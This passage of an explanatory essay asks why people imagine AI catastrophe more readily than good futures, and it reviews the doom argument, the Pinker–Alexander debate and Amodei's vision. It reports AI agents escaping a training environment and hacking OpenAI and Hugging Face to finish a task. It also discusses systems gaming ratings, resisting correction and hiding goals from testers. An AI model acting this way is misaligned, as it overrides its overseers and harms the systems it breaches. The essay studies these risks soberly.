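- **They sound homogeneous.** A writer who wants to be concrete has to describe a particular way of life, but any particular way of life appeals to only a small fraction of people. If everyone in the book lives that way, readers suspect that someone is forcing them to.
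- **They sound alien.** People value many things about their present lives that they would find hard to list. An invented world is bound to leave some of them out, so it feels as though something is missing.

*Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, has all three. Its characters work four hours a day, choose their own jobs, and spend the rest of their time on art, music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky concedes that each of these sounds like an improvement for most people, but he pictured fake smiles and half-hearted games of tennis. Later, readers learn that the community raises children collectively and that thanking someone personally is taboo. By this point, Karnofsky thought the community sounded almost exactly like *Brave New World*, which Aldous Huxley wrote as a warning.

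A writer can avoid the three faults by leaving out the details and promising that people can live as they like. In the most popular utopia in Karnofsky's survey, for example, everyone could afford whatever they wanted and was free to do anything that didn't interfere with other people. But readers can't picture daily life in a world like that, so it has little emotional pull. Adding enough detail to make it vivid brings the three faults back.

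George Orwell had made part of this argument decades earlier. In *Can Socialists Be Happy?*, published in the magazine *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), he named Charles Dickens as one of the very few modern writers who could describe happiness convincingly. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are poor, and they enjoy their Christmas dinner because it comes only once a year. Orwell thought that attempts to describe *permanent* happiness fail because people mostly know happiness as a contrast with something worse. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness means not having toothache.

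Orwell noticed that preachers could terrify a congregation with detailed descriptions of Hell but had only words like "bliss" for Heaven. The Budapest students similarly described their bad future in more detail than their good one.

Karnofsky and Orwell draw different lessons from this. Orwell concluded that socialists should aim for human brotherhood rather than happiness. Karnofsky thinks good futures are possible and only the descriptions of them fail. People from a thousand years ago might well be horrified by a description of today's world, even though it is probably much better than theirs. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky suggests ways to avoid the three faults.

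Karnofsky's survey is weaker evidence than the argument. An average just below 4 out of 5 could mean that most people quite liked a utopia, and some of the low scores may reflect clumsy writing. Disliking a description is also different from being unable to produce one, but the two may be connected, because people who would find a strange society unpleasant can instead imagine the present with a few improvements, as many of the students did.

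### Why the experts hold back

People who work on advanced AI have thought about its benefits more than almost anyone, so they could presumably describe a good future in more detail than a student can, but many of them avoid doing so in public. One reason, which Rudolf and Florence give for policy researchers, is the fear of looking strange. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives several more in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which he wrote partly to explain why the company had talked so much about risks and so little about benefits.

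One of the reasons is that Amodei thinks work on risks makes more difference. The other three are about how talk of benefits sounds:

- **Propaganda.** When an AI company praises AI, people may suspect that it is advertising or trying to distract them from the dangers. Amodei also thinks it is bad for a person's character to spend too much time promoting their own business.
- **Grandiosity.** Amodei dislikes it when company leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Treating a practical technology as a religious mission is dangerous, in Amodei's view, and so is the idea that companies should shape the world by themselves.
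- **"Sci-fi" baggage.** People who discuss radical AI futures often fill them with uploaded minds and space travel. Amodei doesn't object that these are impossible. The worry is that they bring along unstated assumptions about what a good life is, so the result reads like a fantasy for a small subculture and puts most people off.

This adds a social problem to Karnofsky's literary one. Unlike a hospital director describing a better hospital, the head of an AI company who describes the end of most diseases can sound like a cult leader. The company head also has a product to sell, and the description will remind some listeners of science fiction. The same description might sound more believable from a doctor, but few doctors know what future AI systems could do.

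The experts' silence may not explain very much. Amodei broke it with a long essay on health, poverty, peace and work, in which he argued that people need hope as well as fear. The LessWrong user icely points out in *icely's shortform* that people interested in AI safety have written dozens, perhaps hundreds, of essays about good futures. These mostly appear on specialist forums where the public is unlikely to find them, and many may have the "sci-fi" tone that Amodei thinks puts readers off. The public's images of disaster are also much older than any silence from today's AI companies, since *The Terminator* came out in 1984.

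### How much of this is about AI?

Most of these explanations apply to any imagined future, so people would probably find a bad future easier to describe even if AI did not exist. Orwell was writing about socialism and Heaven, and Shrikanth and colleagues asked about the United States and Canada. Screenwriters need conflict and negative headlines attract extra clicks, whatever the subject.

Two of the explanations are partly specific to AI. Decades of films have given people an unusually complete picture of machines rebelling, with characters and a plot that most viewers can recall. AI companies also employ so many of the people who understand the technology best that an expert's account of its benefits easily sounds like an advertisement.

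Superintelligence probably also makes a good future harder to picture, because its best results would depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. A catastrophe is easier to describe because a person can start with the world they know and take things away, such as the people or the electricity. To test how much films about robots matter, researchers could ask the same people to describe good and bad futures for AI and for something that has no well-known monsters in fiction, such as the pension system. If people found the good future just as hard to describe in both cases, the films would matter less than they seem to.

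## Is the expectation of catastrophe a bias or a conclusion?

People can believe something for a bad reason and still be right. Someone who refuses to board a plane because they have just watched a film about a crash has learned nothing about that plane, but its engine may still be faulty, and somebody has to inspect it to find out. Philosophers call accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin the *genetic fallacy*. Films may well explain why so many people picture AI killing everyone, but that has no bearing on whether AI will do it.

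Critics of the AI safety movement often cite its origins as a reason to doubt it. Many of the people who warn of extinction are rationalists, members of a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people think more clearly, or effective altruists, who try to apply similar principles to charity. Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* describes a "weirdo argument", which dismisses these people's warnings because they live unconventional lives. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* is much ruder about both groups and calls their ideas absurd, but grants that AI could be dangerous.

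The origin of a belief matters when people offer the belief itself as evidence. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the post had more than 100 million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

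The warning's value as expert testimony depends partly on how the experts came to believe it, and the science writer Philip Ball complains in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists hardly asked. Coxon spent formative years among rationalists in London, and so may have expected disaster before working at an AI company. If so, the warning is weaker evidence about what the companies have seen. Financial motives can also weaken testimony. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* points out that companies about to sell shares benefit from making their products sound all-powerful. But Jensen Huang, who says people should stay calm, also has a financial interest, because he sells the chips. Even a reader who discounts all of these people still has to assess the argument itself.

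### Four steps to disaster

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the best-known version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the Singularity Institute. Their case, together with Yudkowsky's earlier writing, comes down to roughly this:

1. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals, which means that they will keep looking for ways to bring about some result when obstacles get in the way.
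2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers intended.
3. Most goals leave little room for humans, because people use land, energy and materials that a powerful system could use for something else, and they might try to switch it off.
4. Good outcomes are a small target, so even a system with nearly the right goals would probably miss.

If all four are true, and people build an AI powerful enough to override human decisions, they should expect a disaster unless something unusual prevents it. The AI doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone.

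The argument for the first step is that people want AI systems to finish long, difficult jobs, and a system that gives up at the first obstacle is no use for these. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a training environment where OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. They worked out how to communicate, then hacked OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Singal reports that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face got in touch. The agents apparently did all this to complete a task.

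Sceptics reply that solving problems is different from wanting things. A chess program can beat any grandmaster but has no desire to avoid being switched off. The Hugging Face incident shows that a system can break rules without seeking power, but the agents were working on a task somebody had given them. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that future systems will have lasting goals of their own, which the rest of the argument depends on.

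For the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Most of them know what evolution selected for and don't care. An AI system might likewise understand exactly what its developers want without wanting it too. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service system whenever customers report being satisfied. The system could learn to help customers or to get high ratings, and the developers may not see any difference until it finds a way to fake the ratings.

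One weakness of the analogy is that developers can examine a system and retrain it, while evolution had no such foresight. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, also thinks that the recent incidents look worse than they are. He compares them to crash tests on cars without seat belts or airbags, because many of the incidents happened in tests with the usual safeguards removed. This is a reasonable point about today's systems, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which, unlike a car, might look for ways to remove its own safeguards.

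A researcher can reject much of Yudkowsky's case and still be worried. Alex Turner, who recently resigned from Google DeepMind over a military contract, thinks technical work on alignment is going better than expected and has published a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky. Turner still puts the chance of doom at 25%, as Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

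The standard illustration of the third step is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that follows an instruction to make paperclips by turning everything, including people, into paperclips. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, gives it as the first example of a "preposterous" scenario. Its defenders say that the specific goal doesn't matter, because a system with almost any goal would do better with more resources and would fail if someone shut it down. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for a broad class of simplified environments, in which most possible goals make it best for a perfectly rational agent to keep its options open, which usually includes staying switched on.

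But "most possible goals" may be the wrong thing to count, because developers don't choose goals at random. Most possible combinations of ingredients are inedible, but restaurants serve good food because chefs choose ingredients that go together. So the third step is only as strong as the second, unless a goal can be close to the right one and still lead to disaster.

### How small is the target?

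Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that human values have many parts and that losing just one of them could ruin the future. In one of the essay's examples, an AI that shared every human value except the desire for new experiences might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky has compared this kind of error to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

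A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose the value of a future depends on ten things, such as freedom, friendship and novelty, and each gets a score $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The total could be an average of the scores or a product of them:

$$V_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i \qquad\qquad V_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{10} x_i$$

An AI that gets nine things exactly right and the tenth completely wrong produces a future worth 0.9 if the scores are averaged and 0 if they are multiplied. If it gets all ten slightly wrong, scoring 0.9 on each, the average is still 0.9 but the product falls to about 0.35. Yudkowsky in effect thinks the product is closer to the truth for some of the things people value, but not all. A world could still be excellent without chess, but probably not without anyone conscious to enjoy it.

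The size of the target also depends on which outcomes count as good. If only eutopia counts, nearly every future falls short, including most of those that humans would create without AI. Far more futures count if survival is enough. A system with imperfect values might keep everyone alive and comfortable in a world that wastes most of its potential, which would be a great loss compared with eutopia but would still meet the survival standard. The small-target argument is therefore a better reason to think a near-best future is unlikely than to think everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the third step to conclude that humanity will go extinct.

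The argument also assumes that the AI gets only one attempt. If people could still correct it, they could notice that everyone was reliving the same afternoon over and over, and ask for variety. The first system would then only have to get right that it lets people change it. Pessimists answer that a system with slightly wrong goals has a reason to resist correction, because changing its goals would stop it from achieving its current ones.

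Language models have weakened one part of the case for expecting catastrophe. In 2009, it was natural to imagine programmers trying to write down everything that matters and forgetting boredom. Today's models learn about boredom from billions of pages of human writing, so nobody has to define it. This helps a system know what humans value, but Yudkowsky mainly doubts whether it would care about those values.

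Pinker also objects more generally to arguments like this. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a passage from the same year in which he criticizes people who start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic supports his objection. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%.

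A 6% chance of losing everyone is still enormous, and an AI takeover is only one way for things to go wrong. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks the basic danger is how much power a superintelligence gives to whoever directs it, whether that is a dictator, a doomsday cult or the system itself. Breaking a link in the four-step chain makes a takeover less likely but doesn't remove that danger.

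### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker had doubted AI doom scenarios in print since 2018. On September 20, 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. In the open letter of September 26, Pinker declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated issue to two sides. He set out his arguments in writing instead.

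Pinker first argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He also argues that an intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. For example, a system that designed a new drug would still have to wait to see how it affected patients.

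Pinker also argues that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He takes some risks seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper limits, but thinks careful safety engineering with independent oversight would address them better than talk of doomsday. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them.

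In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. Progress will presumably level off eventually, but he sees no good reason to think this will happen just below the human level. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A cruise ship is bigger than any person, even if people can argue about whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one.

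Alexander also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He points out that in 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two trophies, Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

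Alexander is clearly right about capabilities, but that supports only the assumption that very capable systems are coming. Someone who misjudges how capable models will become can still be right about how they will behave. Pinker's bad forecasts therefore don't refute his strongest point, that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire for power.

Pinker answered on November 23 with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It begins with the passage from the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, where an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary in Rand's voice, picks out another of Pinker's arguments, that AI systems depend on people to make their chips and generate their electricity. Pinker regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse,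 but Alexander expects people to hand control of that work to the machines. The insurance would lose much of its value once robots could run the power stations and chip factories, so they disagree partly about how soon that will happen and whether anyone will stop it.

The two men also disagree about whether it makes sense to put a number on extinction. Alexander's figure has varied. He put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at 20% in June 2026, Pinker cites posts that range from one in five to one in three, and Robbins gives 25% to 30%. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Alexander is more cautious about some of the assumptions behind them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives an even chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will exist by 2034, but says that how fast AI will improve itself is one of the biggest gaps in his understanding.

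Their recommendations are still fairly similar. Both want regulation, although Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI development.

### What the experts can and cannot tell us

Some of the people who expect disaster helped invent the methods they worry about. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, has warned for years that AI systems could take over. Part of his worry comes from how models are trained, not from science fiction. In a version of the second step, he argues that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for actually helping people, so they may learn to game the grading.

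But other experts know the methods well and are much less worried. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median probability of human extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no tested model or method supports such estimates. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who has called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable", says that nobody really knows how to estimate it. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) adds that the usual way to check forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, which is little use for forecasts of human extinction.

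Nielsen suspects some of the disagreement comes from training in different fields. Physicists and chemists have seen how much destructive power ordinary-looking matter can hold, while economists have learned to expect scarcity and bottlenecks. Nielsen also explains why neither side can simply produce the evidence. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take a superintelligence. People who think of a plausible route have good reason to keep quiet about it. If a warning is convincing enough, people may act on it and prevent the disaster.

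GZERO Media complains that the doom argument is vague and that Coxon, when pressed, could offer only a new virus or attacks on infrastructure. A comparison with chess partly answers this complaint, since a weak player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. But that confidence rests on grandmasters' past wins, and superintelligence has no track record. If pessimists don't have to describe the disaster, they still need to say what other evidence could prove them wrong.

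### Biases towards calm

Psychological research also suggests that people might worry too little. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot popularised the term *optimism bias* for the tendency to overestimate the chance of good things happening to us and underestimate the chance of bad ones. In a 2011 experiment, Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own risk of misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, told them the average risk, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than they had guessed. If the average was 30%, for example, someone who had guessed 40% typically moved further towards it than someone who had guessed 20%. Other psychologists have argued that the method can produce this pattern even in people with no bias.

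If the bias is real, people may dismiss warnings about AI because they are bad news. It is hard to be sure, because Sharot's participants were thinking about their own lives, and Americans are more pessimistic about their country's future than about their own. Human extinction would be a disaster for both the country and each person in it, so people might accept the warning when they think about society but still ignore it when making personal plans.

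Another argument for staying calm about AI is that people have raised false alarms before. GZERO Media says that scribes smashed early printing presses and that newspapers once warned of the dangers of radio. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* describes a New York Times essay that places AI in a series of American panics, after climate change and Covid. But not all of these were false alarms, since Covid killed millions of people.

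Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, made the obvious reply to an earlier version of Pinker's case, which is that past mistakes cannot justify writing off every warning. They are still some evidence. Suppose people have issued 20 comparable warnings of the end of the world and all 20 were wrong. A standard rule for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next warning a probability of

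$$\frac{0+1}{20+2} \approx 4.5\%$$

So even if every past warning was a false alarm, the remaining risk is higher than any airline would accept. The calculation also treats AI like earlier technologies such as radio, but AI systems can find ways around their instructions and radios could not. And any record of extinction warnings we could look back on would contain only false alarms, because nobody would be here to count one that came true.

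Experts have been wrong in the other direction too. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said of the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

### What would change the answer?

The expectation of catastrophe is probably a bias in someone who got the idea from a film, but for Christiano or Alexander it is a conclusion, though it could still be wrong. The four-step argument is too strong to dismiss by explaining the psychology of the people who make it, but it falls well short of showing that disaster is nearly certain, as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests it is. Its weakest parts are the second step and the assumption that people will get only one attempt.

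Whether the pessimists or Pinker are right is partly a question of fact. Researchers could train hidden goals into AI systems and see whether colleagues who weren't told about the goals can find and remove them. If the colleagues kept succeeding as the systems became more capable, pessimists would have a good reason to be less worried. If the colleagues began to fail, or if systems learned to hide their goals during tests, Pinker's confidence in careful engineering would be much harder to justify. Neither result would fully settle what happens with a system far more capable than the people testing it.

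## What do people who describe success say the world would be like?

In the best-known descriptions of a good outcome, AI would cure diseases quickly and take over much of the work. The descriptions differ on who would be in charge, and they are vague about where people's money would come from.

The most detailed description is *Machines of Loving Grace*, the October 2024 essay in which Amodei also explained why he had said so little about the benefits before. It covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

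### A country of geniuses

Amodei defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a person working from home can do, such as ordering materials or telling a laboratory which experiments to run, and can work on a task for weeks without supervision. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and the copies can work separately or as a team. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

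In 2024 Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026. It had not arrived by June 2026, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) he thought it likely would if AI kept improving at the same rate for another year or two.

Amodei thinks even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could not do everything at once, because it would run short of things other than intelligence. An air force with plenty of pilots and no planes gains nothing by training more pilots. Similarly, more intelligence does not make cells grow faster. Particle physicists already have many theories and too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Human laws and habits also slow change, and nobody can break the laws of physics. AI could get around some of these limits in time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live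 animals.

### The compressed 21st century

Amodei, who trained as a scientist and worked in biology, is most confident about that field. He predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei says he thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from new tools, such as a kind of microscope or a way to edit genes, that are invented only about once a year. The same few researchers often invent several of them, so skill seems to matter more than luck. Many could also have been invented earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Amodei infers that millions of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries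 at least ten times as fast.

The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because biologists needed much of that time to find out what CRISPR does. They didn't confirm that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. Cleverer people might have done the experiments sooner, but they would still have had to do them.

Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because some experiments take a fixed time and have to be done in order. If a cure depends on three year-long experiments, each building on the last, it will take at least three years. But a country of geniuses could work on a thousand cures at once, so medicine as a whole would move much faster even though each cure still took three years.

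Clinical trials are a further obstacle, and he blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. A trial that looks for an effect half as large needs about four times as many patients. Drugs that work very well need smaller trials and get approval sooner. The Covid vaccines, for example, got approval in nine months.

The table shows what he expects from all this. On an aggressive timeline, he thought it could happen between 2031 and 2036.

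| Problem | Forecast | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Some fast-evolving hospital strains may survive |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths fall by 95% or more | Some rare cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing cures most of the rest | Conditions that affect cells all over the body are harder |
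| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity | Better treatment | No promise of a cure |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions linked to brain structure, such as psychopathy, are harder |
| Ageing | Lifespan doubles to about 150 years | Nobody could confirm this within ten years |

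Some of these forecasts go beyond compressing existing trends. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. A hundred years at that rate would leave

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

of today's death rate, a fall of 87%. Fifty years would bring a fall of only 64%. To reach 95%, AI would have to beat the trend as well as speed it up.

The forecast for lifespan is the shakiest. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei argues that another doubling of life expectancy would be "on trend", because it nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. But that increase came mostly from saving children, who may each gain 70 years of life, and it can't be repeated. Amodei admits that slowing ageing is a different problem, and points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. If a drug added 50% to the average human life, people would live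 to about 112, well short of the 150 that another doubling would mean.

He hopes for progress on mental illness from new drugs, better ways to measure and alter the activity of individual brain cells, ideas borrowed from AI research, and better therapy. He also expects help for people who would never see a psychiatrist, such as someone who loses their temper easily or can't concentrate after lunch. People could also have more of the moments of love, beauty or inspiration that are now rare. He leaves out uploading minds to computers, which he thinks is possible in principle but unlikely within ten years.

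Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought this picture was much too tame, though most people would find it extreme. They objected that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stop improving once it was a little smarter than the best humans. One of them expected that, if AI overtook top experts in 2027 and people went as fast as they could, energy production would grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. The total would be about a million times the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of it would have to come from machinery in space.

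Amodei thinks extra intelligence has diminishing returns. He says so in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, and *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes him telling the columnist Ross Douthat that a "Machine God" might not achieve much more in some fields than 100 million geniuses would. This is plausible in biology, because experiments on cells would still take time. But it assumes that there are few shortcuts, and nobody has looked for them with that much intelligence. If he is wrong, *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a brief early stage of the transition, and the world would soon look very different.

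### Who gets the cures?

Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched rich countries and did little for poor ones. A cure for malaria, for example, does little good if the people who have malaria never receive it. He is less confident that poor countries will benefit than he is about progress in biology, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than problems about proteins.

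He is fairly hopeful about medicine and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some discoveries would make delivery easier. A single-dose vaccine requires far fewer clinic visits than a drug people take each time they fall ill, and scientists could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry a disease without treating any patients.

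His "dream scenario" for the economy is growth of 20% a year in developing countries. Half would come from better economic decisions, perhaps with AI systems acting as finance ministers, and half from the spread of new technology. He says this will not happen by default. He also writes that governments should not hand economic policy to an AI, so it is unclear how much power the AI finance ministers would have.

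According to Amodei, this growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000 a year, to China's current level in five to ten years. In ten years, it would reach

$$\$2{,}000 \times 1.2^{10} \approx \$12{,}400,$$

which is close to China's level of roughly $13,000. After five years it would be only about $5,000, and population growth would lower both figures. He also claims that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, at $75,000 per person. A country would have to start at about $12,000 to do that in ten years. India, which starts at around $2,500, would reach about $15,500. That would be a spectacular improvement in people's lives, but the essay promises several times as much.

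He also worries that some people will refuse the new technology, as some now refuse vaccines, and fall further behind. He doesn't think it would be right to force them, and hopes most will change their minds.

### Who is in charge?

Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace the way he thinks it will favour health. AI could help a government spy on its citizens as easily as it could help a doctor. He is much less confident about the triumph of liberal democracy, which he calls "perhaps not even likely", than about progress against infectious disease.

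He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that develops powerful AI first and keeps advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Eventually, even its worst enemies would be better off accepting the offer than competing. He calls the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

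Within each country, AI could help people claim every benefit the law entitles them to, help judges rule consistently, and coach dissidents. Srđa Popović helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević partly by showing people that many others opposed him too. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Popović that has superhuman skill and that no dictator can block.

The entente has drawn the sharpest criticism of anything in the essay. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. The plan does assume that the coalition can control its own AI, and that its members will stay democratic once nobody can challenge them. By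 January 2026, Amodei was more worried about the second assumption. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that democracies could use the tools they need against autocracies to act against their own citizens.

The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest assumed a different balance of power. It offered $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of the year 2045. Under the ground rules in Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, AGI has existed for at least five years; the United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy equilibrium; and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. The world also had to be one that people would like to live in. According to Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*, the organisers chose 2045 because most people alive now would live to see it,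 and because a more distant world would leave too much open.

Each team in FLI's worldbuilding contest had to write a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022 to 2045. They also wrote stories about a day in someone's life, answered questions about how their world worked, and made a creative piece. Wagner reports about 150 entries and 20 finalists in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*.

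*Core Central* shared second place in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest. Its team came mostly from two research centres at Cambridge, one of them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, 2022). In this world, a single AGI called the Core becomes the system of government. People deal with it through "Avatars", friendly humanoid machines that work as teachers, doctors and therapists or keep people company. The Avatars have some personality of their own but exchange information with the Core almost constantly. According to the institute's podcast about the entry, this eventually takes the world "beyond" nation states.

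In this world, the Avatar that teaches a girl and the Avatar that treats her father's depression would both report to the Core, the system that governs the family. This could work very well if the Core is kind. The teacher would know why the girl was tired, and the therapist would always have her father's complete records. But the father would be telling his secrets to the government, and if the Core's goals were slightly wrong, the family would have no rival state to move to and no independent doctor to ask. CSER quotes the team as saying that their world still has many problems and that AI is helping it move in the right direction.

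The team had to reach this world from an equilibrium between three great powers, and it wasn't obvious that any of them would agree to dissolve itself. Another contestant, on a different episode of the Future of Life Institute podcast, called it "extremely contrived" that AGI arrives as fast as it does in his story and people still handle it well. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would come much more slowly. The rules required plausible worlds, not predictions, and stipulated from the start that nothing had gone badly wrong, so a good entry can make success easier to picture without making it more likely.

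Descriptions of a good world may agree about medicine, but they differ on who would hold power, despite the suggestion at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace* that many different attempts to imagine such a world would lead to roughly the same place. One description has an alliance of democracies with overwhelming military power, and another has a single AGI and no nations at all. Other writers want to avoid both. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) introduces two further options: "tool AI", which stays under close human oversight, and "d/acc", in which many groups develop mainly defensive technology and nobody controls all of it.

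### A day in 2035

Most people will care less about the balance of power than about what they would do on an ordinary day. In 2026 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, released an animated film, *A day in your life in 2035?*, to show them such a day. It follows a woman who works as an AI auditor in a world that AI has changed radically for the better. Elizabeth Cox, formerly a producer of TED's educational videos, worked on the film, and contributors from Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities helped develop its scenario.

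The film shares several hopes with *Machines of Loving Grace*. Breakthroughs that would have taken decades arrive in years, AI strengthens democracy, and people have more time for what matters to them. But its heroine still has a job, which is to check on AI. In *Core Central*, by contrast, machines teach and treat patients.

One viewer who commented on the film found its future lonely and did not consider it a good one. The auditor seems to live and work alone, nobody else appears on her commute, and she meets her friends online. The schoolchildren each sit with a screen. The viewer also wondered why the auditor travels to talk to someone in person: "Doesn't he have a phone?" The viewer would have liked to see children playing together outdoors and colleagues arguing about what the AI had found.

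This is one person's reaction, and a short film about one woman's day may leave out other people because they are hard to animate. Still, the complaint is a good example of Karnofsky's problem with utopias, because the film was concrete enough for a viewer to notice what was missing.

The complaint also matches the fear of alienation in the British survey by Cave and colleagues. Companion avatars could make loneliness worse, or could help people who have nobody else. Amodei expects relationships to be the main source of meaning once work matters less, and says he already enjoys swimming and video games without being the best at either. In 2026 he was more worried, and imagined people who are "puppeted" by AI systems that tell them what to do and say at every moment, and who end up with a successful life they can take no pride in. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* is about whether life without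 necessary work could still have a point.

### Who gets paid?

In 2024, Amodei found the economic question harder than the question of meaning. He expected people to keep their jobs for a while because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from surgery. People might keep some work for the same reason, even if AI systems could do it better.

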